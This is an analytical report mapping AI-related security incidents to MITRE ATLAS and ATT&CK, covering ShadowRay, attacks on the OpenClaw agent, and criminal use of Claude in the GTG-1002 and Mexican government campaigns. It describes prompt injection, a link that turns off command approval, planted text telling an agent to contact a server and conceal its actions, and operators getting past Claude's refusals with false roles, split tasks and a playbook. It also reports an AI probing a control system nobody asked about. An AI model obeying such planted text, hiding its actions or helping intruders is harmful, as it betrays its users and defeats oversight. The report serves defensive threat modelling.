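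The first two measures would have prevented the attack, and Lumelsky and Elbaz recommend much the same ones. They are also cheap, but a firm had to know its cluster was open before it would think of applying them, and neither D3FEND nor a scanner that skipped disputed flaws could reveal this. Anyscale's checking tool could, but it was released only after the attacks became public.

File permissions show why a matching artifact isn't enough. Linux normally lets only an administrator read the password file, but this protection failed because the intruders' jobs ran with an administrator's rights. Running Ray under a restricted account would have protected the password file, but not the processors or any keys that Ray's own jobs needed.

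A firm might also have caught the intruders by checking the cluster's job history, where Oligo Security found the commands that opened remote shells. In the second campaign, it could have found the hidden miner by comparing Ray's figures for processor use with the machine's own.

### Are most attacks on AI systems ordinary IT attacks?

ShadowRay supports the view that most attacks on AI systems are ordinary IT attacks. If that view is right, a firm should spend most of its effort on firewalls, passwords and updates, and relatively little on poisoned data or misleading inputs.

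The 18 incidents in the July 2026 ATLAS file allow a rough test. The file's other 50 case studies are exercises by researchers, which show what is possible but not what criminals choose to do. Based on MITRE's descriptions, the adversary acted on a model in eight incidents, used only ordinary IT methods in six, and combined both approaches in two. In the remaining two, the adversary used AI as a tool against a conventional target.

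The eight attacks on models include the Shanghai tax fraud and the false unemployment claims in California. In another, from 2016, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce abusive messages. The largest by volume is a set of campaigns that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese AI companies, which used about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries to train their own models on Claude's answers.

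The six ordinary cases are as follows.

| Incident | How the adversary got in | What the adversary gained or could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Clearview AI, 2020 | A misconfigured server let anyone register for the private code store | Keys to storage holding 70,000 videos |
| PyTorch, 2022 | A malicious package had the same name as a genuine component | Files and login keys from developers' machines |
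| ShadowRay, 2023–24 | An interface had no login | Computing power, passwords and keys |
| LLM Jacking, 2024 | A known flaw in web software led to readable cloud credentials | Access to language models, for resale to other criminals |
| Malicious models on Hugging Face, 2025 | Model files contained malware that the site's scanner missed | Remote control of any machine that loaded them |
| Postmark, 2025 | An imitation email tool turned malicious after it had become popular | Copies of all emails that AI agents sent through it |

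Ordinary methods alone therefore account for six of the 16 incidents in which an AI system was the target, or eight if the two mixed cases are included. Neither figure is a majority, so the claim fails as a description of ATLAS, but the sorting depends on judgement. The man in California used forged driving licences as well as wigs, which someone could fairly call ordinary identity fraud. Moving his case would leave seven incidents on each side and two mixed.

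The count is a much poorer guide to attacks outside the catalogue. MITRE collects cases that teach something about AI, so it has little reason to include a routine theft of passwords from an AI company. Ordinary attacks are probably more common in practice than in ATLAS. Some attacks on models are missing too, since a firm may never notice that someone has poisoned its data, but there are probably too few of these to offset the missing ordinary attacks.

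Counting incidents also gives each one the same weight. ShadowRay is one case with hundreds of compromised clusters, while in the Clearview case a single security firm gained access to a code repository, with no known harm to anyone. Counting victims instead might make ordinary attacks a clear majority, but there is no sensible way to compare a hijacked cluster with a false tax invoice or a million queries to a chatbot.

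The answer also depends on what counts as an attack on AI. The intruders wanted processors, so a cluster used for weather forecasting might have served them just as well. The OECD's *Critical Unpatched Ray AI Framework Vulnerability Exploited in Widespread Attacks* (2024) nevertheless classifies ShadowRay as an AI incident because Ray is used for AI work. It also lists the corruption of models among the harms that occurred, whereas Oligo Security reports only that the intruders could have corrupted models. A dataset that includes every attack on a machine that runs models will consist mostly of IT attacks.

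On that broad definition the claim is probably true, because the machines and accounts around a model face the same attacks as any others. But it is a poor reason to ignore attacks on the model itself. The face forgers could still have taken money from a tax office with a perfectly secured network, and a firm could have lost its keys through an open Ray interface even if its model was well tested.

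The exercises in ATLAS suggest that the balance might shift towards prompt injection. Roughly half of the 50 involve it, mostly against chatbots and AI agents that read outside material. Only two of the 18 incidents involved a prompt that an adversary had planted, and both attacks failed. One was the unfinished malware that Check Point found. In the other, in July 2025, someone used a badly restricted access key to add code to Amazon's programming assistant. The code contained instructions for an AI agent to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon distributed it to customers, but an error in the code prevented it from running.

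## OpenClaw: attacks on an AI agent that acts on a user's computer

OpenClaw is a free program that lets a language model operate a user's computer. The user writes to it through a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Telegram, and it can read files, run commands and use the user's other accounts. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, first published it in November 2025. He renamed it several times in its first months, so early reports call it Clawdbot or Moltbot.

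*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), by security testers who examined the code in February, describes how OpenClaw works. A module called the gateway runs on the user's computer. When a message arrives, the gateway sends it to the model along with the chat history, a list of permitted tools and any installed skills (add-on packages). The model can then answer or call a tool that runs a command. The testers consider OpenClaw representative of commercial agents too, because companies often copy or adapt open-source projects like it.

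According to the IT services company Conscia, users routinely give OpenClaw access to the whole disk, the command line and the login tokens for their other accounts. Without that access, it can't do much of what people install it for. One of its maintainers warned that the project is "far too dangerous" for anyone who can't use a command line.

An agent such as OpenClaw can act on the text it reads. In ordinary software, a threat modeller can usually treat text as harmless unless a bug lets it run as code. Anyone who can put text in front of OpenClaw, such as the sender of an email or the owner of a web page, can try to give it orders, which it would carry out with the user's permissions. For each source of text, the threat model therefore has to record who can write there and what the agent could do after reading it.

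### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In a direct prompt injection, the adversary writes to the model. With a simple chatbot, users mostly do this to get answers that the developer wanted to block. The attack is more serious against an agent that receives messages from people other than its user. OpenClaw's security documentation page *Execution (AML.TA0005)* gives messages in the connected chat apps as the route for this attack.

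An indirect injection, like the white text in the bookkeeper's email, is hidden in material the agent reads while working for its user. ATLAS also has a third form, Triggered, in which a user action or system event activates the malicious prompt.

Direct and indirect injection can be hard to tell apart. Suppose an agent belongs to a group chat and a stranger posts an instruction there. If the agent accepts orders from everyone in the group, the injection is direct. If the agent's owner asks for a summary of the chat and the agent obeys the stranger's message while reading it, the injection is indirect. The owner could stop the direct injection by having the agent accept orders only from known senders, but this would not stop the indirect one, even though the message is the same.

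ATT&CK now covers both direct and indirect prompt injection, but arranges them differently from ATLAS. Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, a study guide to version 20, lists Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698) and Direct Prompt Injection (T1699) as two new techniques under Execution. In ATLAS, they are sub-techniques of LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051). A product that detects both would therefore add two techniques to an ATT&CK coverage score but only one to an ATLAS score. ATT&CK has no separate equivalent of Triggered, another ATLAS sub-technique.

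Prompt injection is difficult to fix because it exploits an ability that developers want models to have. Microsoft (2025) explains that developers train modern models to follow instructions in ordinary language, which lets users set them new tasks but also made the attack possible. Developers can filter suspicious text or train the model to resist injected instructions, but neither is fully reliable. They can also limit what the agent may do after it reads outside content. D3FEND doesn't yet link any of these measures to prompt injection.

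### Four attacks in ten days

MITRE (2026) published an investigation of OpenClaw on 9 February, with contributions from its Center for Threat-Informed Defense. It covers four attacks from roughly the previous two weeks. In the table, a container is a compartment that separates a program from the rest of the computer.

| Date in 2026 | ATLAS case | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January | AML.CS0048 | Found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces open to the internet, read login details from the configuration file, and gained full control of the container by chatting with the agent |
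| 26 January | AML.CS0049 | Published a skill containing a hidden prompt that made the agent run their code |
| 1 February | AML.CS0050 | Made a link that, with one click, changed the agent's settings and ran commands outside the container |
| 3 February | AML.CS0051 | Made a web page that brought any agent reading it under their remote control |

MITRE calls these "critical incidents", but security researchers carried out all four, and its report includes no criminal attacks. The poisoned skill was downloaded more than 4,000 times in an hour, but the researchers had exploited flaws in the registry's API to make it look trustworthy. MITRE doesn't make clear how many of those downloads were by real users.

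The security company Trellix found that criminals attacked OpenClaw in the same weeks, in late January and February. The first campaign, ClawHavoc, spread malicious skills through the same registry. Trellix counts more than 300 "skills/platforms" involved. The campaign began by tricking users into starting the attack themselves, a method criminals have long used with ordinary software.

The one-click attack is the only one for which MITRE gives a CVE number, CVE-2026-25253. It uses cross-site request forgery, in which a web page makes the visitor's browser send a request that another program trusts, in this case the gateway on the visitor's own computer. According to PromptRiskDB, which republishes the ATLAS case, the page's script turned off the setting that asks the user to approve commands. It then switched the agent from running commands inside the container to running them directly on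 the computer. MITRE says the whole attack takes milliseconds, which is too fast for a user to intervene. Conscia gives the flaw a severity of 8.8 out of 10 and reports that version 2026.1.29 fixed it.

The other weaknesses the report describes are mostly design choices, which a single patch is less likely to fix. OpenClaw stored text from web pages, orders from its user and output from skills in one memory, without recording which sources to trust or when to delete each item. The agent that read untrusted material could also delete files and send data out without approval. Skills ran with all of the agent's privileges. These findings describe the program as it was in February. Version 2.0 came out in August, so anyone using the report for a current threat model should check which findings still apply.

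Users describe similar combinations of faults. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) examined 162 Reddit posts and 180 reports on OpenClaw's code-hosting site, all about security. The researchers matched each problem to a standard list of software weaknesses and studied how they become more serious when an agent has memory, tools and credentials. This evidence is useful because it doesn't rely on staged attacks, but users can report only the problems they notice, and they might not notice a successful hidden injection.

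### The seven new techniques and the chokepoints

MITRE says the investigation discovered seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw", but doesn't mark which of the 14 techniques in its table they are. At least seven of the 14 closely match entries that the AI security company Zenity had already helped add to ATLAS, and five of those entries date from before OpenClaw's first release. Another, Escape to Host, already existed in ATT&CK as T1611. The claim is therefore hard to take literally, but it may mean that OpenClaw had weaknesses that made these techniques possible. One column of the table describes those weaknesses.

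*MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026), the Center's announcement of the report, says the team mapped the attacks to find "chokepoint techniques that adversaries rely on". According to the report, the most common were direct and indirect prompt injection, the use of the agent's tools, and changes to its configuration.

A technique can be common without being a chokepoint, which is a step that an adversary can't avoid. MITRE's summary of the one-click attack includes no prompt injection, since the web page sent its requests to the gateway without needing to manipulate the model. Even perfect protection against prompt injection would not have stopped it. Running commands is closer to a chokepoint because all four attacks led to it. Removing the command tool from an agent that only needs to sort email would have blocked or badly weakened each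 attack.

Another defence is to require a person to approve risky actions, which MITRE recommends for several techniques. The one-click attack began by switching approval off, so the setting protects the user only if it is stored where neither the agent nor a web page can change it.

MITRE had no mitigation for changes to an agent's configuration, one of the most common techniques. The table marks mitigations for this technique, Escape to Host and malicious links as "Still Under Investigation". These are the main steps of the one-click attack, for which PromptRiskDB also lists no defences. The best response available to users was to install the update.

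### From a web page to the command line

The attack of 3 February shows how an adversary can get from a model to the machine it runs on. Researchers at HiddenLayer, an AI security company, wrote a web page with hidden instructions. They also imitated control tokens, the markers that separate the developer's instructions, the user's messages and tool results in the text a model receives. This made part of the page look as though it came from a more trusted source.

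The first six rows of the table outline this attack, with labels an analyst might choose. The last row is an invented continuation.

| Step | ATLAS | ATT&CK v20 | Found in | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent opens the page | Drive-by Compromise (AML.T0078) | Drive-by Compromise (T1189) | Both | Network team: a normal visit to a website |
| The model takes the page's text as instructions | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001) | Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698) | Both | AI team, if it records what the model reads |
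| The model calls the tool that runs commands | AI Agent Tool Invocation | None | ATLAS only | AI team: an entry in the log of tool calls |
| A script runs on the computer | Command and Scripting Interpreter | Command and Scripting Interpreter (T1059) | Both | Endpoint team, which monitors the firm's computers |
| The script adds instructions that the agent will read in future sessions | AI Agent Context Poisoning | None | ATLAS only | Endpoint team: a changed file. AI team: a changed prompt |
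| The agent asks the researchers' server for tasks | Command and Control, as a tactic | Web Protocols (T1071.001) | Both | Network team: repeated visits to an unfamiliar address |
| A task makes a program start whenever the computer does | None | Boot or Logon Autostart Execution (T1547) | ATT&CK only | Endpoint team |

The attack moves from the model to the host machine between the third and fourth rows. Before that, the adversary has only produced text, so an endpoint product may have nothing to examine. Afterwards a program is running, but it may not look suspicious, because OpenClaw routinely starts command lines and an alarm for every command would go off constantly.

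The AI team's records, by contrast, show that the model called a tool, but the call may look like something the user wanted. The suspicious part is that the agent reads an unknown web page and then runs a command the user never mentioned. To detect this sequence, someone has to combine the two teams' logs. Many firms would have only the endpoint and network records, because an employee might install OpenClaw without telling anyone.

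In the fifth row, the attack targets the model again rather than the machine. The planted text instructed the agent to check the server for new tasks whenever the user greeted it, and to say little about what it had done. If an endpoint team deleted the script and restarted the computer, the text would remain, and the agent would contact the server again at the user's next greeting.

*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) presents 205 test cases for six OpenClaw-type agents and argues that testers must assess the model and the software around it as one system. The 13 test categories correspond to 13 of the 14 tactics that the ATT&CK Enterprise matrix had until April. The missing tactic is Command and Control, so the categories have no obvious place for the remote control that HiddenLayer demonstrated. They also don't include either of the two tactics that exist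 only in ATLAS.

### How ATLAS took in agents

ATLAS had some material on agents before OpenClaw existed. An earlier case from Zenity Labs concerns Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work. When a user asks Copilot for a supplier's bank details, text planted by an attacker makes it give false ones. A bookkeeper who trusted the answer could pay the wrong account, even though nobody had broken into the firm's network.

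In autumn 2025, Zenity and MITRE made the larger change, adding 14 techniques and sub-techniques from Zenity's matrix of attacks on agents. Some cover lasting changes to an agent's memory, a long conversation or its configuration files. Others describe how an adversary finds out which data and tools an agent can reach and which events activate it. The rest deal with stealing credentials and data.

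That October, MITRE also added the Lateral Movement tactic. Its definition in the MITRE ATLAS (2026) data file describes agents as valuable targets because they often have more permissions than a standard user account. An intruder with a junior employee's password might therefore gain more by taking over an agent than by attacking another person's account.

Zenity also describes five techniques from the first update of 2026:

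- AI Service API (AML.T0096) covers adversaries who use an AI provider's interface as part of an attack. The example is SesameOp, a backdoor that received its commands through an OpenAI service, so its traffic could pass for normal use of AI.
- AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting (AML.T0098) means using an agent to search connected services, such as a document store, for passwords and keys.
- AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099) means placing false or malicious content where an agent's tools will retrieve it.
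- AI Agent Clickbait (AML.T0100) covers pages designed to make an AI-operated browser click a button or copy harmful code.
- Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0101) means using the agent's own tools to delete files.

Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 84 techniques for the November 2025 release, compared with 101 in July 2026. Cunningham and Dotter report that the project that expanded the coverage of agents also moved ATLAS to monthly releases, set up a faster process for investigating new incidents, and helped produce the first "Rapid Response Report". That report is probably the OpenClaw investigation.

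### Faster updates and thin evidence

MITRE published the investigation six days after the last of the four attacks it covers. ATT&CK added its two prompt injection techniques eight months later, too late for anyone designing an agent in the spring. OpenClaw's developers use ATLAS terms in their draft *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, which covers the agent, the gateway, the chat connections and the skill registry. Each entry lists the ATLAS technique for a threat, the current defences and the remaining risk.

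But working quickly leaves little time to learn which attacks criminals will adopt. MITRE's report suggests using a technique's maturity as a proxy for how likely attackers are to use it, but four demonstrations by researchers can't support that inference, because researchers may prefer surprising methods to the dull ones that criminals use.

Evidence of harm from prompt injection in general remains limited. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that prompt injection still ranks first in the latest list of risks to language model applications from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. *What is indirect prompt injection and does it work*, from BCS, a British professional body for computing, discusses whether there have been real incidents. Its examples include flaws in Slack's AI and GitHub Copilot, and a researcher's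 demonstration that planted text could stay in ChatGPT's memory and keep leaking data across sessions. None of these examples is a known theft, although some thefts may have gone unnoticed.

Several of the companies that supplied the evidence also sell protection against these attacks. Zenity helped write many of the agent techniques, and HiddenLayer carried out one of the four attacks. Their demonstrations can still be sound, but a buyer should be wary when a vendor advertises coverage of techniques it helped define.

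Frequent updates also change technique names. MITRE renamed LLM Plugin Compromise to AI Agent Tool Invocation in October 2025, so an older report may use a name that no longer appears in the matrix. The OpenClaw report lists Prompt Smuggling via Public-Facing Application, apparently the technique that ATLAS now calls Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093). The report's table has no technique numbers to confirm this.

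Early entries are worth this trouble for developers, because a wrong or badly named technique wastes perhaps an hour of reading, while a missing one could leave a dangerous design in place. Security teams that report coverage to managers have more reason to wait, because a monthly release could lower their coverage percentage even though their defences are no worse. They could avoid this by updating the matrix they measure against once or twice a year, while still reading the new entries each month.

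### Attacks from one agent on another

Agents increasingly pass work to each other, and an adversary who controls one may be able to use it against the next. Zenity includes interactions between agents among the gaps that organisations often find when they compare their monitoring with ATLAS. The ATLAS matrix has the same gap in part, since none of the 19 techniques and sub-techniques in Zenity's two lists is specifically about one agent deceiving another.

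ATLAS can still describe most of such an attack. Suppose one agent reads the bookkeeper's mail and a second one makes payments. A malicious email could cause the first agent to send the second a false payment request. An analyst could label both the email and the request as indirect prompt injection, and the adversary's move from one agent to the other as Lateral Movement. These labels don't explain why the second agent accepted the request. It may have accepted any message from inside the firm, or it may have checked the sender's identity correctly and received a genuine message from an agent already under the adversary's control. Better authentication would help with the first fault but not the second.

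The gap matters more because one of MITRE's mitigations for OpenClaw is to divide an agent into separate components, so that the part reading untrusted material can't also take powerful actions. This is sensible, but the parts still have to communicate. If the reading part can forward an adversary's text unchanged, the acting part is exposed to the same prompt injection from a source it is more likely to trust. A stricter design would let the reading part send only fixed fields, such as an invoice number and an amount, and have the acting part check them against the firm's records before paying.

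## Hackers who use AI as a tool: 832 banned accounts

In the attacks on OpenClaw, the adversary had to turn someone else's agent against its user. An adversary can also open an account with an AI company and ask a model for help. AI is then a tool of the attack, and the target may be a firm that uses no AI. A firm can limit what its own agent may do, but it can't control an intruder's agent. It has to protect the systems that the intruder's agent will attack.

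In some attacks, the adversary first attacks the victim's AI and then uses it as a tool against the same victim. VentureBeat, a technology news site, describes malicious software packages from August 2025 that hijacked AI tools already installed on victims' computers, including Claude and Gemini. The packages made these tools generate commands for stealing login details and cryptocurrency, and the attack affected more than 90 organisations.

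### What the accounts used AI for

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers extracted techniques from Anthropic's summaries of what each account had done and matched them to ATT&CK version 18, the current version at the time. The resulting 13,873 observations covered 482 techniques and sub-techniques and all 14 tactics in that version.

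| What the user wanted from Claude | ATT&CK v18 | Share of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Help with building tools for an attack | Develop Capabilities (T1587) | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | Obfuscated Files or Information (T1027) | 64.7% |
| Collecting files from a computer | Data from Local System (T1005) | 55.9% |
| Weakening security software | Impair Defenses (T1562) | 54.9% |
| Moving from one machine to others | Lateral Movement (a tactic) | 6.5% |

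Most of these people used Claude to prepare an attack. Of the 574 accounts that developed capabilities, 560 worked on malware. Only 54 accounts used Claude for lateral movement, which takes place inside a victim's network. Anthropic sees only what people ask Claude, so others may have got that far by hand or with older tools without being counted.

The pattern shifted slightly between the first and second halves of the year. Account Discovery, in which an intruder looks for user accounts on a system, became 8.9% more common, while Develop Capabilities fell by 12% and Phishing by 8.6%. Intruders usually look for accounts once they are already inside a system, so the change suggests a move from preparation towards live attacks.

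Anthropic banned more accounts than the 832, and chose these because it had enough detail to match their activity to ATT&CK. This selection probably favours people who did a lot and left a clear record. The sample also leaves out hackers Anthropic failed to catch and those who used another company's model or ran one on their own computer. The study treats each account as one actor, though a person can hold several. Guru and colleagues write that the number of actors using AI for cyber operations is growing. That may well be true, but a selected sample from one company can't establish it.

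### The risk score

The share of accounts in the study with a medium or higher risk rating rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Anthropic bases the rating on a score it devised, from 0 to 100, which adds together the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact.

Anthropic adds the three parts of its risk score so that a zero in one part doesn't make the whole risk zero, as it would in the more common security formulas that multiply their parts. Suppose each part ran from 0 to 10, and someone with a threat profile of 7 had Claude write working malware, for a contribution of 8, but had no known victim, for an impact of 0. Multiplying would give a risk of 0, while adding gives 15 out of 30, so the case still gets attention before anyone uses the malware. Anthropic also wanted to catch the opposite case, in which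 an inexperienced user with no harmful intent creates something dangerous by accident.

The score measures how concerning a case is to Anthropic. It doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, so a rise from 33% to 56% is not a rise in successful break-ins. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the increase. The average score was 46.8, and if many accounts were close to the line between low and medium, a small general increase in scores could have moved a large number of them across it.

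Some of the study's correlations may also come partly from its scoring method. Accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, and the researchers call lateral movement the strongest marker of a high-risk actor. But their scoring also gives lateral movement one of the highest risk weights, so these accounts should score higher anyway. To check for a similar problem with technical skill, the researchers removed it from the score, and the ranking of the accounts hardly changed.

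### GTG-1002: thirty techniques and an agent to link them

One actor, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, reached the maximum score of 100. Anthropic disclosed its campaign in November 2025. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, a spying group with likely links to China attacked about 30 organisations in September 2025, including technology companies, banks, chemical firms and government bodies.

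The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on a computer set up for security testing and connected the agent to scanners, password crackers and other free tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of giving a model access to software. To get past Claude's refusals, the operators gave it a false role and divided the attack into small tasks.

According to MITRE's account of the campaign, Claude Code then scanned the targets' networks and found a flaw that let an outsider make a server send requests on their behalf. It wrote a program to exploit the flaw and used it to get in. Inside, it took authentication certificates from configuration files, tested stolen passwords on other devices, and searched databases for accounts with high privileges. It also created a hidden account for later use, sorted the stolen data, and wrote a summary that the operators approved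 before any data left the network.

TechNadu's *Chinese State-Sponsored GTG-1002 Leverages Claude AI and MCP for Cyberespionage* reports that people chose the targets and supervised the main points of escalation, while the AI carried out 80–90% of the attack. Several break-ins succeeded.

The campaign looked unremarkable in ATT&CK's terms. Guru and colleagues count 30 techniques across 13 tactics. That is more than the median of 16 techniques per account in their sample, but dozens of medium-risk actors had a profile like GTG-1002's, and several low-risk actors used more than 30 techniques. Across the sample, the number of techniques was only weakly correlated with the risk score (r = 0.27). A firm that ranked its likely adversaries by number of techniques would have put several low-risk actors above GTG-1002.

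The researchers conclude that GTG-1002 stood out for the way it used an agent to link the techniques. That is plausible, but the score alone can't prove it, because the score includes impact. The group had broken into government systems in several countries, which would have raised its total however it got in. GTG-1002 is also a single case. Since 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, using an agent was not unusual in itself. If the researchers are right, the difference lay in the software the group built around the agent.

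### Whether ATT&CK needs an entry for this

ATT&CK has no technique number for an AI agent that directs a whole attack or decides by itself where to go next. Guru and colleagues want MITRE to add categories that span existing techniques to cover this behaviour, and say Anthropic is discussing this with MITRE.

They also report that all 13,873 observations fitted an existing ATT&CK category. The method made this result likely, so it is not strong evidence that the matrix is complete at the level of single steps. The researchers looked for techniques in each summary and matched them to ATT&CK, which made a behaviour with no counterpart there unlikely to be recorded as an observation. For example, the agent's linking of steps is the study's main finding but is not among the 13,873 observations.

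The usual reply, and a good one, is that ATT&CK records behaviour, whoever or whatever performs it. A port scan sends the same kind of traffic whether a person or Claude Code started it, and the same alarm can detect both. ATT&CK has never had a technique number for the human leader who plans an intrusion and directs the others, so it's not obvious why an AI in that role should get one. MITRE described GTG-1002 with 26 techniques and sub-techniques, and in 22 of them it names Claude Code as the means of carrying out the step.

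THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) summarises research from around the Black Hat security conference in August, which also found that AI adds speed and scale to attacks without replacing known methods. VentureBeat describes one case in which a small group of Russian speakers used commercial AI tools to break into more than 600 firewalls in 55 countries within five weeks. They got in through exposed management pages and weak passwords, both of which defenders already knew how to prevent.

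But a fast attack can defeat a defence even when every step is familiar. An alarm that an analyst reads the next morning may be good enough against an intruder who needs a week. According to figures from the security company CrowdStrike, cited by VentureBeat, the average time criminals take to move on from the first machine they enter had fallen to 29 minutes, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. These figures cover criminal intrusions both with and without AI, but they show how little time a person may have to react. A list of technique numbers doesn't include timing, so two attacks with the same list can require very different responses.

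MITRE's own record of GTG-1002 also supports Anthropic's complaint to some extent, because it puts information about how the agent linked the steps under techniques where few analysts would look for it. MITRE lists the servers through which the agent coordinated its tools under Compromise Infrastructure: Server (T1584.004), which covers taking over other people's servers, although it describes servers that the group itself operated. It lists the agent's notes on its progress under Generate Content (T1683), which it defines mainly in terms of false identities and deception.

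MITRE's list of GTG-1002's techniques is also incomplete. Guru and colleagues name three techniques that GTG-1002 used in its live operations: SSH (T1021.004), Exploitation of Remote Services (T1210) and Archive Collected Data (T1560). MITRE's list omits all three and includes no Lateral Movement techniques, although its introduction mentions lateral movement. MITRE explains in MITRE ATT&CK's *Campaigns* that such lists cover only what public reports reveal. Anyone who used MITRE's lists to compare adversaries would therefore miss GTG-1002's lateral movement, which Anthropic considers the best sign of a dangerous actor.

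A reasonable compromise would be to leave the techniques unchanged and add a field to each campaign for how much of it ran without a person. This would keep the matrix as a list of behaviours. It would also fit existing practice, as ATT&CK already defines Automated Collection (T1119) and Automated Exfiltration (T1020) partly by the lack of human involvement.

Investigators who can't see an intruder's requests to an AI model would have to guess how to fill in the field. Anthropic knew about the agent because it could see the group's requests to Claude, whereas the victims saw scans and logins. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, studied an intruder in Mexico who ran a series of numbered scripts, each correcting the last. It judged this consistent with the use of a language model, though a patient human programmer might leave the same trail. Unit 42 had better evidence in that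 case only because the intruder had left a server with a chat interface for language models open to the internet.

So the new field would be most useful to AI companies, which can detect an agent at work and stop it. Anthropic says it is developing ways to recognise attacks in which an agent carries out many steps by itself. The bookkeeper's firm would probably benefit more from responding faster to the alarms it already has than from the new field.

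### AI-related entries in versions 19 and 20

MITRE has added several AI-related techniques to ATT&CK in 2026. They cover AI both as a tool and as a target.

| ATT&CK entry | Added in | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence (T1588.007) | before v19 | Tool: the adversary obtains access to a model |
| Query Public AI Services (T1682) | v19 | Tool: the adversary asks a model about possible targets |
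| Generate Content (T1683), with Written Content and Audio-Visual Content | v19 | Tool, but optional: a person may have made the content |
| Direct Prompt Injection (T1699) | v20 | Target |
| Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698) | v20 | Target |

Rees also marks Anti-Automation Evasion (T1696), under Stealth, as new in version 20. Judging by the name, it covers ways to escape automated checks, which may or may not use AI.

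MITRE ATT&CK's *Generate Content* technique classifies adversaries' behaviour regardless of the tool they use. They may write the material themselves, get it from someone else or produce it with AI, and a false invoice gets the same technique number in each case.

MITRE ATT&CK's *Query Public AI Services* (2026) departs from this principle. It covers adversaries who use a model to find people to target, study an organisation's structure or work out which technologies it uses. The Iranian group APT42 has used language models to look for official email addresses, and the North Korean group Kimsuky has used them to identify think tanks and experts. Finding the same addresses with a search engine would fall under a different technique, Search Open Websites/Domains (T1593). MITRE thus separates these two techniques by whether the adversary used AI, which weakens the argument that it couldn't do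 the same for an agent that runs an attack.

These additions don't give a defender much to act on. MITRE notes that a firm can't easily prevent the queries, because they happen outside its network, and advises it to look for later stages of the attack. MITRE D3FEND's *Generate Content* doesn't help either, because it has no artifacts for that technique. A firm worried about AI-written invoices would do better to look up Phishing, since the message has to reach someone before it can do harm.

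Neither version seems to contain what Anthropic asked for. None of the new techniques that Rees marks in the columns from Reconnaissance to Defense Impairment covers an agent that links the steps of an attack. MITRE did not need Anthropic's study to know about GTG-1002, though, since MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*, a data file for version 19, already includes the campaign.

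### The breach of Mexican government bodies

Version 20 added a second campaign of this kind, which MITRE describes in the release notes as "an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure". MITRE presents it as one of the main additions, alongside attacks on US water utilities.

The Israeli security firm Gambit Security discovered the breach. VentureBeat reports that the intruders took 150 gigabytes of data. Their victims were the tax authority, the national electoral authority, four states, the capital's civil registry and Monterrey's water utility. The data included documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. VentureBeat also writes of 195 million taxpayers, but Mexico has far fewer people than that, so many taxpayers must have had more than one record.

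Other details vary between reports. VentureBeat says the attack lasted about a month. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* dates it from December 2025 to mid-February 2026 and counts nine government agencies. Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, counts 11 government organisations and the water utility in *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*. Nobody has publicly identified the intruders.

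The intruders began by telling Claude that it was an expert tester looking for flaws with the owners' permission. Claude resisted, and resisted more strongly when they told it to delete logs, because a legitimate tester has no need to hide. The intruders then stopped arguing and gave it a detailed playbook, which overcame its resistance. Claude produced thousands of reports listing which internal systems to attack next and which passwords to use. When Claude got stuck, the intruders asked ChatGPT for advice on lateral movement.

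As Gambit describes these reports, the AI in the Mexico attack often chose the next target and a person acted on its advice. This is almost the reverse of GTG-1002, where people chose the targets and the AI carried out most of the work. If both attacks used the same techniques, an analyst would give them the same numbers. A campaign field that recorded only the degree of automation would also miss the difference, so it would be better to record separately who made the decisions and who carried them out.

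The OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026) reports that the intruders compromised the water utility's office IT and tried to enter its control systems. Dragos reports that the AI identified a neighbouring industrial control system although nobody had asked it to look for one. A threat model based on what these intruders apparently wanted, government data, might have left those control systems out.

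Some later attacks were much less impressive. In April 2026, Unit 42 watched an intruder in a related campaign fail repeatedly to copy the password files of a Mexican transport organisation before finding a workaround. This was OS Credential Dumping (T1003), and the repeated attempts gave defenders several chances to notice it. Trend Micro, another security company, found two apparently separate groups, one Spanish-speaking and one Portuguese-speaking, that used AI agents and familiar hacking tools against governments and financial organisations in Latin America. In November, *China-nexus actor uses AI tool in campaign targeting US defense, semiconductor industries* (Jones, 2026) reported a further case elsewhere.

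### Where ATLAS also lists AI as a tool

ATLAS includes techniques for adversaries who use AI as a tool, although Cunningham and Dotter describe it as a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Besides the phishing and command-writing techniques that could move to ATT&CK, it has an entry called *Generative AI* (AML.T0016.002), which PromptRiskDB reproduces. This entry covers adversaries who obtain a language model to help with an operation. ATT&CK's Artificial Intelligence (T1588.007) describes nearly the same act.

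ATLAS and ATT&CK also overlap on deepfakes. If a criminal clones the voice of the bookkeeper's employer and phones to demand an urgent payment, an analyst could record the fake voice as Generate Deepfakes (AML.T0088) in ATLAS or as Audio-Visual Content (T1683.002) in ATT&CK.

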